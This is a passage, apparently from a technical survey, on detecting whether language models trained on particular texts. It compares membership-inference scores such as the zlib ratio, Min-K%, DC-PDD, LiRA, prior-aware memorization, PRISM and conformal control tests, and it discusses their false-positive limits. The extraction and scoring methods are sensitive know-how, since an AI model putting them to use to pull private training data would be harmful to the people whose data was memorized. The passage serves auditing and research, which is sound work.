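| Ratio to the medium GPT-2 | 38 | 33 | 45 |

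The zlib ratio had the highest count in every column, ahead even of the comparisons with smaller neural models. But it mostly found common text, such as news headlines, licences and strings that recur across forums and wikis. Only one of its finds was a high-entropy string, such as a random identifier, compared with 13 for the smallest GPT-2 and 10 for the medium one. A licence contains little internal repetition, so zlib compresses it about as well as any other prose. GPT-2, however, had trained on thousands of copies and assigns it a very low surprisal, so the ratio is low and the licence is flagged as a find.

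These counts of top-ranked outputs that matched training text depend on how much memorized text the samples contained, which is why the count for plain perplexity rose from 9 to 39 when only the prompts changed. The experiment had no control group of non-members, so it gives no false-positive rate. It showed that GPT-2 outputs training text and that the zlib ratio helps to find it, but it did not test whether a low ratio is good evidence that the model trained on a passage someone already has.

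### What compression leaves out

Because zlib detects only repetition within the text, it misses most of what makes language predictable. Anyone who reads English expects "up" after "before anyone had woken", but zlib encodes each of its letters in the same 8 bits as any other. It also stores no facts. Pythia completed a list of enzyme names before it had trained on that list. The list contains few internal repeats, so its zlib ratio would probably be low and it would look memorized. In a run of page numbers, zlib can reuse recurring digits and commas, but it cannot apply the rule of adding one.

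*SOFT* (2025) says that the compressed length approximates how common a sentence is, but that the ratio still misjudges non-members with very few uncommon tokens. An ordinary business letter is an example of such text.

Short strings cause a different problem. The compressed output always includes six bytes of header and checksum, so the three letters "abc" compress to 11 bytes. The loop of four declarations of love and a loop of eight both compress to 23 bytes. The six fixed bytes hardly matter for a sample of 256 tokens, but they can make up a large part of the denominator for a name or a telephone number.

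### Capital letters, rare tokens and word frequencies

Other scores replace the compressor with a different yardstick. The lowercase comparison, also from the GPT-2 study, runs the model on the text twice:

lowercase ratio = perplexity of the text ÷ perplexity of the same text in lower case

If a model has memorized a headline with its capitals, changing them to lower case should make the text harder for the model to predict, so a low ratio suggests memorization. In the GPT-2 experiment, this score favoured headlines and error logs, which have irregular capitals. But a model also learns from other text that names begin with a capital and that error codes are often written in capitals, so a ratio below one may reflect these conventions rather than memorization. The comparison is useless for text already in lower case and for scripts without capitals, such as Chinese.

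Min-K% looks only at the tokens that the model predicts worst. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, start from the hypothesis that an unseen text usually contains a few outlier words with very low probability, while a text from the training data is less likely to. The score is the average log-probability of the k% least probable tokens:

Min-K% = (1/E) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

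The sum is over those tokens, and E is their number. With k = 20, which Shi and colleagues chose after a small trial, the score for the ferry sentence depends on two of its ten tokens. If these are "ferry" at 0.001 and "Dover" at 0.01, the average of their natural logarithms is −5.8. If memorization raised both to 0.5, the score would be −0.7. Scores closer to zero count as evidence of membership.

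Shi and colleagues tested the method on WikiMIA, a benchmark they built from Wikipedia articles about events, 394 created before 2017 and 394 created after the start of 2023. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a score more indicative of membership than a randomly chosen non-member does, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. Averaged over five models, Min-K% reached 0.72, perplexity 0.67, the zlib ratio 0.65 and the lowercase ratio 0.61.

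Min-K% has a weakness for plain language. A text made up of everyday words may contain no improbable token at all, even if the model never trained on it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a constructed example in which an unseen text with words like "boys" and "great" scores −0.88 and a training text with "erudite" and "conundrum" scores −2.94, so the test gets both wrong. Their own method, DC-PDD, gives more weight to rare tokens:

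token score = −p(token | preceding tokens) × log f(token)

Here p is the model's probability for a token and f is the token's share of a large public corpus (about 15 gigabytes of web text for DC-PDD). A token with a probability of 0.5 scores 2.3 if it makes up one in a hundred tokens of the corpus and 6.9 if it makes up one in a million, using natural logarithms. DC-PDD caps these scores and averages them over the first occurrence of each token in the text, since later occurrences are easier to predict. A high average suggests that the text was in the training data.

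The cap can undo much of the correction. Zhang and colleagues set it at 0.01 for Wikipedia articles and patents. A token that accounts for one in 10,000 tokens in the corpus reaches that cap once the model gives it a probability of about 0.1%, and a higher probability does not raise its score. With a cap this low, the method comes close to counting the tokens to which the model gave more than a very small probability.

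The frequencies also ignore context. "Francisco" is a rare word, but it is easy to predict after "San". DC-PDD gives "San Francisco" a high score, although any competent model of English would predict it.

### Members and non-members from the same source

DC-PDD won a best-paper award at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, in 2024. On a test with book excerpts, it reached an AUC of 0.73 for a version of GPT-3, compared with 0.64 for Min-K% and 0.54 for the zlib ratio. But this test, like WikiMIA, takes its non-members from a later period than its members. Topics, names and style change over the years, so a score can separate the two groups without detecting whether the model was trained on them.

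Pratyush Maini and Anshuman Suri retested DC-PDD in *Reassessing EMNLP 2024's Best Paper* (ICLR Blogposts), using Wikipedia articles from the Pile's training and validation sets. On Pythia 6.9B, DC-PDD had an AUC of 0.54, compared with 0.53 for plain loss and 0.54 for the zlib ratio. They then compared two groups of articles that the model had not trained on, recent ones from WikiMIA and older ones from the Pile's validation set. A sound membership test should score 0.5 here because neither group was in the training data, but DC-PDD scored 0.67. Zhang and colleagues had reported 0.70 for the same model on the original WikiMIA, so most of that apparent success could come from the dates of the articles.

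Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, found a cleaner way to match the groups. Developers shuffle the data before training, so the texts used before any given point in training come from the same distribution as those scheduled for later. If the developers saved a copy of the model at that point, the earlier texts are members for that copy and the later ones are non-members. Wang and colleagues did this with Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and with OLMo 7B, using 1,000 texts from each group. As a check, they trained classifiers on the texts alone. These scored between 0.49 and 0.51, close to chance, so simple features of the text did not distinguish the groups. On WikiMIA, by contrast, an earlier classifier that only counted words had identified 94.7% of the members at a false-positive rate of 5%.

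On the matched texts, the scores almost stopped working:

| Score | AUC, Pythia 2.8B | AUC, OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.506 | 0.505 |
| zlib ratio | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| Min-K% | 0.489 | 0.504 |

The standard error is about 0.013, so none of these values differs reliably from guessing. With the threshold set to give a false-positive rate of 1%, the zlib ratio also did little better than guessing, identifying 1.6% of the members for Pythia and 1.9% for OLMo. If half of all tested texts were members, a text flagged at the Pythia rate would have a 62% probability of being a member. With only 1,000 members, even that slight advantage may be noise.

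The signal was also weak in other tests. *EL-MIA* (2025), which tests for sensitive details such as names, reports an AUC of 0.51 to 0.52 for the zlib ratio and up to 0.54 for Min-K%. For fine-tuned models, *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports values between about 0.55 and 0.60 for loss, zlib, lowercase and Min-K%. In Koike and colleagues' comparison of 15 methods on five kinds of text and five sizes of Pythia, the zlib ratio ranked tenth.

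These results are consistent with the finding that 67 of 100 GPT-2 samples were memorized. An AUC averages over randomly chosen members, and models memorize only a small fraction of their training data. Carlini and colleagues examined the outputs with the most extreme scores among 200,000, where memorized text is concentrated, and GPT-2 had also trained on its data about 12 times. Wang and colleagues tested models of at most 7 billion parameters on text the models had trained on about once, and they say the scores may work better on particular kinds of text, such as computer code. The scores remain useful for deciding which of many outputs to inspect, but a low zlib ratio is very weak evidence that a model trained on a particular article.

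### The same suffix after other prompts

All of the scores so far judge a text as a whole. A more recent one, prior-aware memorization, asks whether the suffix depends on its prefix. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the example of a model that continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". The training data may contain this exact sentence, but the name is a common placeholder, and the model might produce it after many other prompts. They therefore compare two probabilities under the same model:

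prior-aware score = P(suffix | its own prefix) ÷ average P(suffix | random prefix)

Suppose two suffixes each have a probability of 0.20 after their own prefixes. A test that used only this probability would treat them alike. One suffix is a famous name with an average probability of 10⁻⁴ after random prefixes, so its score is 2,000. The other is an obscure product code with an average of 10⁻⁹, so its score is 200 million.

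The method needs no retraining. A researcher draws random prefixes from the training data, runs the model on each one followed by the suffix, and averages the suffix's probabilities. Tiwari and colleagues used 5,000 prefixes. They prove that this average is unbiased and that its variance is at most 1/(4 × 5,000), which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.007. This bound is of little use for rare suffixes, whose true average may be millions of times smaller. The actual error may be far below the bound, but a few prefixes that make the suffix unusually likely can still dominate the average.

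To count as memorized, a sequence must pass two thresholds. The probability of its suffix given its prefix must exceed 1% for suffixes of four tokens, or 0.01% for suffixes of 50. Its prior-aware score must also exceed the average score of a dozen or so stock sentences, such as "I look forward to hearing from you soon", each split into a prefix and a suffix of equal length. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that this second threshold does not guarantee any particular false-positive rate.

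Tiwari and colleagues checked the prior-aware score against counterfactual memorization, which compares models trained with and without a given sequence. They trained small GPT-2 models on Wikipedia text and chose 50 prefix-suffix pairs in which the suffix was a name, ranging from very common names to names that occur once. For each pair, they trained another model without it. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, so the prior-aware score accounts for about half of the variation in the counterfactual one. The score is a reasonable way to rank sequences, which is all they claim for it. They tested only names and a model with 124 million parameters.

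They then applied the score to larger models, Llama and Meta's older OPT family, with up to 13 billion parameters. In the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that passed the first threshold, which earlier studies would have called memorized, failed the second. The failure rate was highest for names of four tokens. Even in a set of sequences that each occur only once in the Pile, about 40% failed. The failure rate generally rose with model size, which Tiwari and colleagues attribute to larger models generalizing better from common or similar text.

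A score of 3 does not seem to mean "three times as likely". One printed example, a 50-token suffix from a scene between a ship's purser and a woman called Emma, has a score of 1.48. Taken literally, this would mean that the model is only 1.48 times as likely to produce the rest of the scene after its opening as after a random web page, which is hard to believe of such specific text. The printed scores may be averages per token, which need not change which sequences fail as long as the threshold is calculated the same way.

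The stock sentences also set a demanding standard because they score high themselves. For example, "and consideration" is much more likely after "Thank you for your time" than after a random web page. A passage that fails may just have a weaker link between its halves than a stock sentence does.

### What a low or high prior-aware score leaves open

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the sequences that fail could have been produced without training on them specifically. This is true, at most, of the exact combination of prefix and suffix, because a suffix may be common in a model's output only because it was common in the training data. One of the low-scoring examples is "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski". A model can't work out the name of the Watergate prosecutor from the rules of English, so it must have learned the name from text about him. The low score shows only that the model could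 have learned the name without this particular sentence.

The retraining check has the same limit. When Tiwari and colleagues removed a pair such as "I live in the" and "United States of America", they left every other occurrence of "United States of America" in the training data, so their baseline model still trained on the phrase, though not on the pair. They also observe that exposure can raise both probabilities in the score, which lowers the ratio for some of the most strongly memorized sequences. A publisher who wants to know whether a model trained on a much-quoted sentence could get a low score because the sentence appeared in the data so often.

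A suffix can also score high without being memorized, because the method corrects for suffixes that are likely after any text but not for those a reader could infer from the prefix. The numbers from 4,029 to 4,040 would score very high after a list that runs from 4,017 to 4,028, because they are almost certain there and very unlikely after a random web page. Boilerplate can score high too, since a licence clause rarely follows random text but reliably follows the clause before it. Tiwari and colleagues find terms and conditions among their high-scoring sequences.

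The random prefixes must also resemble the training data, or the average in the denominator will be wrong. This is easy to arrange when the training data are public, but when they are secret, a researcher has to guess what a typical prefix would be. Tiwari and colleagues leave the choice of prefixes for chatbots further trained on conversations as an open problem.

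## Comparison with models trained on other data

The most direct way to estimate how predictable a passage is without exposure to it is to score it with a second model that was not trained on it. If this reference model is as good at English as the tested model and gives the passage a surprisal of 150 bits, while the tested model gives it 2 bits, general predictability cannot explain the gap. It is hard to find a reference model that is equally capable and was not trained on the passage.

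### The ratio between two models

The simplest comparison divides one probability by the other:

likelihood ratio = P(text | tested model) ÷ P(text | reference model)

The base-2 logarithm of this ratio is the surprisal under the reference model minus the surprisal under the tested model. The table shows this difference for three 50-token passages, using invented surprisals.

| Text | Tested model | Reference model | Difference | Likelihood ratio |
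|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence clause | 10 bits | 12 bits | 2 bits | 4 |
| Diary entry that only the tested model trained on | 12 bits | 140 bits | 128 bits | about 3 × 10³⁸ |
| Diary entry that neither model trained on | 130 bits | 140 bits | 10 bits | about 1,000 |

The tested model assigns about equally high probability to the licence clause and the first diary entry. The reference model also assigns high probability to the licence clause, so the ratio stays small, but it cannot predict the diary entry, so the ratio there is large. The zlib ratio could not distinguish the two passages in this way.

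The second diary entry has a ratio of about 1,000 although neither model trained on it. The tested model is slightly better at predicting English, by 0.2 bits per token, and over 50 tokens that advantage compounds to a factor of about 1,000. A ratio above one therefore means little until a researcher knows what ratios occur for texts the tested model did not train on. The ratio compares how well two models predict a text, so a value of 1,000 does not make it 1,000 times as likely that the tested model trained on that text.

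If the two models use different tokenizers, the comparison has to use total surprisal over the same characters, because per-token averages would be in different units.

### Choosing a reference model

A smaller model from the same family is the easiest choice. It usually shares the tested model's tokenizer, and in the GPT-2 study, the ratio to the smallest GPT-2 found far more random identifiers than the zlib ratio did. But developers often train all sizes of a family on the same data, as with the Pythia models trained on the Pile. The comparison can then detect a rare string that only the large model memorized, but it misses a famous passage that both memorized. The small model is also worse at predicting English, which inflates the ratio for text outside the training data.

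A model trained on a restricted corpus avoids the shared exposure, at least in principle. For a novel under copyright, the corpus could contain only public domain and openly licensed text. The Common Pile is an eight-terabyte collection of such text, and Shetty, Haque and colleagues drew documents from it for the experiments in *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*. However, an openly licensed web page may still quote the novel. A model trained on government reports and old books would also have too high a surprisal on contemporary novels in general.

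Researchers can also choose a reference model by its training cutoff. If a text first appeared in 2024, a model whose training data end in 2022 cannot have trained on it. Such a model is older and usually weaker, and its training data lack the names and events that entered the news between the cutoff and the text's publication.

Each of these choices gives a single reference model, which differs from the tested model in many ways besides exposure to the text. To isolate the effect of exposure, researchers have to train models themselves, some with the text and some without it.

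### Counterfactual memorization

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define memorization of a document as the average difference that its presence in the training data makes:

counterfactual memorization = average accuracy of models trained with the document − average accuracy of models trained without it

Accuracy here is the share of the document's tokens that a model ranks first, given the true text up to that point. The estimate takes four steps:

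1. Draw many random subsets of equal size from a collection of documents.
2. Train one model on each subset.
3. For a given document, sort the models into an IN group, whose subsets contained the document, and an OUT group, whose subsets did not.
4. Average the accuracy on that document in each group and subtract.

The same models can be used for every document, since each document is in some training subsets and not in others. Zhang and colleagues used about 2.1 million documents each from news, general web pages and Wikipedia. For each collection, they trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the data. Each document therefore has about 100 models that were trained on it (IN) and 300 that were not (OUT).

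Some of their scores for news documents were:

| Document | Counterfactual memorization |
|---|---|
| An announcement entirely in capital letters | 0.65 |
| A recipe for pork and noodle soup | 0.58 |
| A report on a Texas student's suspension | 0.28 |
| A notice of new stock options, written from a template | 0.04 |

The IN models' token accuracy on the first document was 65 percentage points higher than the OUT models'. For the stock-options notice the gap was only 4 points, because the OUT models had trained on near-identical notices about other companies. The gap was also small for the hardest documents, because even the IN models failed to learn them.

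This measure uses the strict baseline described earlier, a model trained on everything except one document, so a licence scores near zero even if every model can reproduce it. The size of the scores also reflects heavy training. The models made 60 passes through their data and began to overfit after about five, whereas developers of large models often make only one.

### From an average effect to a verdict on one model

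Counterfactual memorization measures how much exposure typically changes a score. It does not decide whether one particular model had exposure. The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, uses the same two groups of models to make that decision. It comes from Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, and proceeds as follows:

1. Draw N random training sets from a pool, arranged so that each text is in exactly half of them, and train a reference model on each set.
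2. Score the text with every reference model.
3. Fit one normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, to the scores of the IN models and another to those of the OUT models. This takes four numbers, a mean and a variance for each group.
4. Score the text with the tested model and read off the height of each curve at that score.
5. Divide the height of the IN curve by that of the OUT curve, and declare the text a member if the result exceeds a threshold.

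Suppose a diary entry has an average surprisal of 140 bits under the OUT models and 122 bits under the IN models, with a standard deviation of 6 bits in both groups. The tested model gives it 125 bits. This is 15 bits from the OUT average and 3 bits from the IN average, so the ratio of the two heights is

exp[(15² − 3²) ÷ (2 × 6²)] = exp(3) ≈ 20

A surprisal of 125 bits is about 20 times as likely from a model trained on the entry as from one trained without it. If half of all such models were trained on the entry, the chance that this one was is about 95%. The simpler ratio between two models compares 125 bits with the OUT average of 140 and gives 2¹⁵, or about 33,000. This greatly overstates the evidence, because models trained without the entry already differ from one another by several bits.

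An offline version of LiRA omits the IN models, so a researcher can train all the reference models before knowing which text is in dispute. It estimates how often a model without exposure to the text would score at least as well as the tested model. In the example, 125 bits is 2.5 standard deviations below the OUT average. Assuming a normal distribution, the probability of a score that low or lower is 0.6%.

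The fitted curves account for some texts being harder to predict than others, which plain loss does not. Carlini and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 for 20 passes on half of a set of one million Wikipedia sentences and used 256 reference models. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a threshold on plain loss identified 0.1% of the members, no better than guessing. LiRA did better but identified only 1.4%, even after 20 passes.

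### What 256 reference models can certify

A researcher can avoid assuming normal curves by ranking the models by their surprisal for the text. Suppose the tested model had no exposure to the text and its developers trained it in the same way as the N OUT models. Each of the N + 1 models is then equally likely to have the lowest surprisal, so the chance that the tested model has it is 1/(N + 1).

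With 256 reference models, the lowest false-positive rate that a rank can certify is 1/257, or 0.39%. Even if the tested model gives the text 2 bits and all the others give it more than 130, it still only ranks first out of 257. Cooper and colleagues derive this limit for a comparison with N control texts, and the same arithmetic holds for models. In LiRA's usual setup the limit is 1/129, or 0.78%, because only half of its 256 models are OUT models, meaning they were trained without the given text. Certifying a rate of 0.1% by rank would take 999 such models.

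The normal curve uses the distance between scores as well as their order, so it can assign much smaller probabilities. Those probabilities come from extending the curve to scores that no reference model has reached. Suppose the tested model gave the diary entry 110 bits, five standard deviations below the OUT average. A normal curve puts the chance of a score that low at about one in 3.5 million. A curve with the same mean and standard deviation but heavier tails (Student's t with five degrees of freedom) puts it at about one in 1,500. With 128 scores, most of them within two standard deviations of the mean, a researcher has little basis for choosing between these answers.

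Carlini and colleagues found that, for image classifiers, neither the loss nor the model's confidence p followed a normal curve, but log(p/(1 − p)) approximately did. They report results at a false-positive rate of 0.001%, far below 0.39%. This does not contradict the rank limit, because they obtained those rates by counting errors over a very large number of texts whose membership they knew. Such a rate describes the test's average performance and does not show how reliable its verdict on one disputed text is.

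### LiRA on larger language models

Because LiRA needs so many reference models, researchers had mostly tried it on small models and small datasets. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. For every experiment, they trained each model on a random half of a fixed pool of web pages from the public C4 dataset. The largest training sets held 50 million pages.

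In the ordinary setting, with one pass over an amount of text suited to the model's size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 for a model with 489 million parameters to 0.699 for one with 85 million. It did not rise or fall steadily with size, and was 0.553 for the billion-parameter model. Adding reference models brought diminishing gains. The AUC rose by 13.3% from 1 to 8 reference models, and by 0.2% from 128 to 256.

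Repetition made a larger difference. Hayes and colleagues trained one 44-million-parameter model for a single pass over a full dataset and another for two passes over half of it, so that the total amount of text was the same. The AUC was 0.620 with one pass and 0.744 with two. A 140-million-parameter model reached 0.797 after ten passes over a full dataset. These results fit *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), which reports a strong relationship between LiRA's success and the ratio of a model's loss on new data to its loss on training data. After a single pass, a large model's two losses differ little.

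LiRA's verdicts on individual texts were also unstable. For many training texts, its chance of a correct identification was close to 50% and varied with the tested model and the random order of the training data. Texts from late in training were easier to identify than texts from early on, and longer texts tended to be easier than short ones.

LiRA's most confident predictions were also often wrong. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores for the 140-million-parameter model, 287 were not members. Half of the pool were non-members, so a random choice of 1,000 texts would have included about 500. A text can score high because the model trained on it or because the fitted curves are inaccurate for that text, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

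None of the 713 members was practical to extract. Given the first 50 tokens of the most extractable member, an adversary would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of obtaining the next 50, which implies a generation probability of about one in 100,000. LiRA detects the slight shifts in probability that a single exposure causes on ordinary texts, whereas verbatim reproduction of a novel involves shifts of a hundred bits or more on a few texts. A low AUC for LiRA is therefore no reason to treat such reproduction as weak evidence, and a positive LiRA verdict does not imply that the model can reproduce the text.

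### When the comparison is unfair

Every method in this family assumes that the reference models had no exposure to the passage. This assumption fails easily, because a passage may remain in the training data as part of a review, a forum post or a second edition after someone has removed the original. A contaminated reference model assigns the passage too low a surprisal, which shrinks the difference between its surprisal and the tested model's. This error makes false accusations against developers less likely, but it can hide memorization completely when both models trained on copies of the same text.

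A difference in skill has the opposite effect, because it can make a model appear to have trained on text it never saw. In the example above, models without exposure gave the diary entry 140 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 6. Suppose a newer, larger model predicts every diary about 15 bits better than those reference models do. It would give this entry 125 bits without having trained on it, and the offline test would give the same 0.6% as before. Adding more reference models of the old kind would not reveal the mistake, because they would only measure the wrong average more precisely. A researcher can look for the mistake by checking whether the tested model also scores about 15 bits better on diaries that no model could have trained on.

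Both problems stem from the requirement that the tested model, without exposure to the passage, would be a fair draw from the same family as the reference models. The training sets need not overlap. Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA worked just as well when the reference models and the tested model shared no training examples, but the data still came from one source and the researchers controlled the training. A commercial model may differ from any available reference model in size, tokenizer, data mixture and later training on conversations. Each of these differences can change the passage's surprisal more than a single exposure would.

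### The objection that the null cannot be sampled

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody can make this comparison fairly for a finished production model. They first define the false-positive rate for an accusation against a developer. They imagine that the developer has collected the disputed text and then tosses a coin to decide whether to remove it before training. The false-positive rate is the probability, over the randomness of training, that the test flags the text when the developer removed it.

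To estimate that probability, a researcher would have to retrain the model many times on all of its training data except the text. An outsider does not know the rest of the training data or the training procedure. Even someone who knew both could not afford to retrain a large commercial model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing or future membership test can bound its false-positive rate in this situation.

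Testing the one available model on other texts does not solve the problem, as they show with an artificial example. Suppose that half of all models trained without a certain text give it a loss of 0 and the other half give it a loss of 1, while every model gives every other unseen text a loss of 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 has no false positives on the other texts, but its false-positive rate for the text in question is 50%. A researcher who has only one model cannot observe this variation between models.

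They also question what it means to train a model "without" a published text. In a thought experiment, J. K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random, with "Harry Potter" and "Leo Osborne" equally likely. A developer then removes every excerpt of her books from the training data. The model will still give the real text a higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne, because it trained on encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter. A fair baseline would need a model trained on a web in which all of these pages discuss Leo Osborne. A reference model trained only on openly licensed text has the same problem, since Wikipedia is openly licensed.

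### Replies, and the evidence that remains

One reply is to randomize the text instead of the model. If a publisher plants a randomly drawn string before publication, the draw fixes the false-positive rate, as described earlier, and no retraining is needed. The model may behave oddly on a particular string, but the publisher is unlikely to draw that one. Zhang and colleagues accept such strings, provided that they are meaningless and nobody copies them elsewhere.

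They accept watermarked text on similar grounds. A random key divides the vocabulary into green and red lists, and the owner words the text to slightly favour green tokens. A model that trains on enough of this text picks up the preference. In one of their illustrations, an output contains 28 green tokens where a human writer would produce about 9. The probability of this happening by chance is 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. Like planted strings, watermarks only help owners who prepared their text before releasing it.

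Cooper and colleagues make a different reply, which also applies to older texts. They keep the tested model fixed and compare the disputed text with similar texts that are known non-members. If the disputed text were also a non-member drawn in the same way, its score would come from the same distribution as theirs, so each possible rank would have a known probability. This bounds the average rate at which the test wrongly flags non-member texts. It does not bound the quantity in the coin-toss argument, which concerns a single text and many models, so it does not rule out a text like the one with the 50% rate. The strength of the reply also depends on how well the known non-members match the disputed text.

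Zhang and colleagues also accept verbatim extraction, which makes their conclusion less sweeping than the title suggests. They propose an approximate bound:

false-positive rate ≲ number of prompts tried ÷ number of plausible outputs

The bound on the probability of a chance match assumes that all plausible outputs are about equally likely beforehand. After "1 2 3 4" there is essentially one plausible continuation, so a match is no evidence that the model was trained on the text. The opening of a newspaper report has enormously many plausible continuations. If a continuation has 150 bits of surprisal under a model that was not trained on it, that corresponds to about 2¹⁵⁰ equally likely outputs, and trying a thousand prompts raises the bound only to about 2⁻¹⁴⁰. For a licence clause with 10 bits of surprisal, a thousand prompts raise the bound to about one, so a match cannot rule out chance.

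They admit that nobody can easily determine the number of plausible outputs. Counting them amounts to estimating the surprisal without exposure, which again requires a reference model or comparable texts, but the estimate can be rough. If it is wrong by 50 bits, the bound for the newspaper report is still below 10⁻²⁷, whereas an error of 15 bits was enough to invalidate the test on the diary entry. The objection therefore undermines claims based on a slight advantage over a reference model, but not those based on long, unpredictable matches. Even a long match may come from another copy of the text, as with the quotations in Phi 4's output.

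Zhang and colleagues consider membership tests sound in laboratories, where researchers control the training data and can retrain the model.

### Reference probabilities for single tokens

Reference models can also guide extraction during generation. Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, study training sequences that greedy decoding almost reproduces. For each ten-token suffix, they count the tokens that are not the model's first choice given the true preceding text. In samples from seven parts of the Pile, Pythia 6.9B ranked all ten tokens first for 10.5% of the training sequences, and eight or nine of them first for about another 19%.

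To recover the missing tokens, they rescore the 20 most probable candidates at each step:

token score = 2 × P(token | tested model) ÷ (1.5 × P(token | reference model) + 0.5)

Suppose the tested model gives a generic word a probability of 0.45 and the true word from the training text 0.40, so greedy decoding picks the generic word. If the reference model gives them 0.40 and 0.05, the generic word scores 0.82 and the true word scores 1.39, so the method picks the true word. The constant 0.5 keeps very rare words from scoring too high. A nonsense word with a probability of 0.01 in the tested model and 0.0001 in the reference model would rank above both words under a plain ratio, but here it scores only 0.04. Chen and Shokri report that the method recovers some suffixes in which greedy decoding gets one or two tokens wrong.

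They describe the remaining 89.5% of sequences, those with at least one token not ranked first, as partially memorized. That label is too generous because the count covers only sequences from the training data. A model that had never seen a sequence would also rank many tokens of its ten-token suffix first, such as those in the second half of a common phrase. Their reference model, Pythia 70M, was also trained on the Pile. They argue that so small a model memorizes little, which makes it a reasonable guide for choosing between candidate words. But as a baseline for how predictable a suffix is without exposure, it has the same faults as any smaller model trained on the same data.

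### Testing for the absence of exposure

A developer may want to show that a model did *not* train on a dataset. A membership test that finds no evidence of training cannot show this, because most training data leaves no detectable trace in the model. In *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, Shetty and colleagues present PRISM, a method that looks for positive evidence that a dataset was not used in training.

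PRISM is based on the idea that ranking documents by how hard they are to predict should give broadly similar orders for models that were not trained on them, and that training on the documents disturbs this order. It scores each document with a refined form of Min-K%, which adjusts every token's log-probability for the mean and spread of log-probabilities over the whole vocabulary. It then compares the models' rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. For a set of Wikipedia texts, the correlation between Pythia 410M and Pythia 1B was 0.84 when neither had been trained on them. After Shetty and colleagues trained the smaller model further on data that included these texts, the correlation fell to 0.25.

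A single correlation has no natural cut-off, so PRISM adds a second to compare it with. It takes a reference model known not to have seen the disputed documents and trains a copy of it on them, while also training the copy to imitate the tested model's probabilities. The copy approximates how the tested model would behave after exposure to the documents. If the tested model's ranking agrees more closely with the original reference model's than with the copy's, this is evidence that the tested model was not trained on the documents. Resampling the documents 10,000 times shows whether the difference could be due to chance in which documents were included.

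At a significance level of 5%, PRISM correctly cleared four Pythia models of training on any of eight datasets. The further-trained model had trained on all eight, and PRISM did not clear it of any. That model had also trained on about six billion tokens of other text, which alone might have disturbed its rankings. Shetty and colleagues therefore tested it on held-back portions of the same datasets. PRISM correctly cleared it for seven of the eight, and the eighth result was inconclusive.

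These results depend heavily on the reference model. When Shetty and colleagues used Pythia 70M or 160M instead of a larger one, PRISM wrongly concluded that the further-trained model had not trained on three of the four datasets they tried, with p-values as low as 0.0004. The p-value measures only how reliably one correlation exceeds the other. Inferring from it that a model did not train on a dataset relies on experiments with a few small models and assumes that the developer used either the whole dataset or none of it. PRISM also becomes less stable with fewer than about 150 documents, so it cannot show that a model did not train on one disputed book or article.

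## Comparison with similar text the model never saw

Few people can afford to train hundreds of reference models to test whether a model was trained on their text. They can instead use the suspected model alone to score the disputed passage and several thousand controls, which are similar passages the model cannot have trained on, and count how many controls score as high as the disputed passage.

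Earlier extraction studies made such comparisons, mostly as informal checks. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a formal test and call the disputed passage the "candidate".

### Choosing and scoring the controls

A researcher should select the controls by the same rule that would have selected the candidate if it were not in the training data. The controls then share the candidate's source, format and length, and any other feature that affects the score. For a Wikipedia article from 2022, suitable controls might be Wikipedia articles from 2024, provided the model's training data end in 2023.

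The candidate and every control must also be scored in the same way, with the same model, decoding rule, choice of prompts and metric. If a researcher tried a hundred prompts on the candidate and kept the best result, but tried only one on each control, the candidate might get a better score because of the extra attempts.

Scoring the candidate and the controls the same way cancels out anything that raises all their scores together. For example, an instruction to repeat a supplied text helps the controls as much as the candidate. Repetitive text can also raise scores. In an informal trial, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the nonsense phrase "green pizza telescope" several times in a row, and the model continued the loop with high probability. If the controls are loops too, a looping candidate does not stand out, so the researcher needs no separate filter for repetition.

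### The conformal test

The null hypothesis is that the candidate is a non-member from the same source as the controls. With N controls, the conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) ÷ (N + 1)

The extra 1 in the numerator and in the denominator stands for the candidate itself. The researcher claims memorization if p is no greater than the target false-positive rate. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the results look like this:

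| Controls scoring at least as high | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/5,001 = 0.020% | Memorized |
| 4 | 5/5,001 = 0.09998% | Memorized |
| 5 | 6/5,001 = 0.120% | No claim |

A candidate therefore passes if at most four controls reach its score, so the threshold it must exceed is the fifth-highest control score. In general, the threshold's rank among the control scores, counted from the highest, is the target rate times N + 1, rounded down. Here 0.001 × 5,001 = 5.001, which rounds down to 5. The rate the test guarantees is 5/5,001, slightly below the target.

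The number of controls limits how strict the test can be, just as the number of reference models does when a researcher ranks models. With 5,000 controls, no p-value can be lower than 0.02%, and reaching 0.01% takes at least 9,999.

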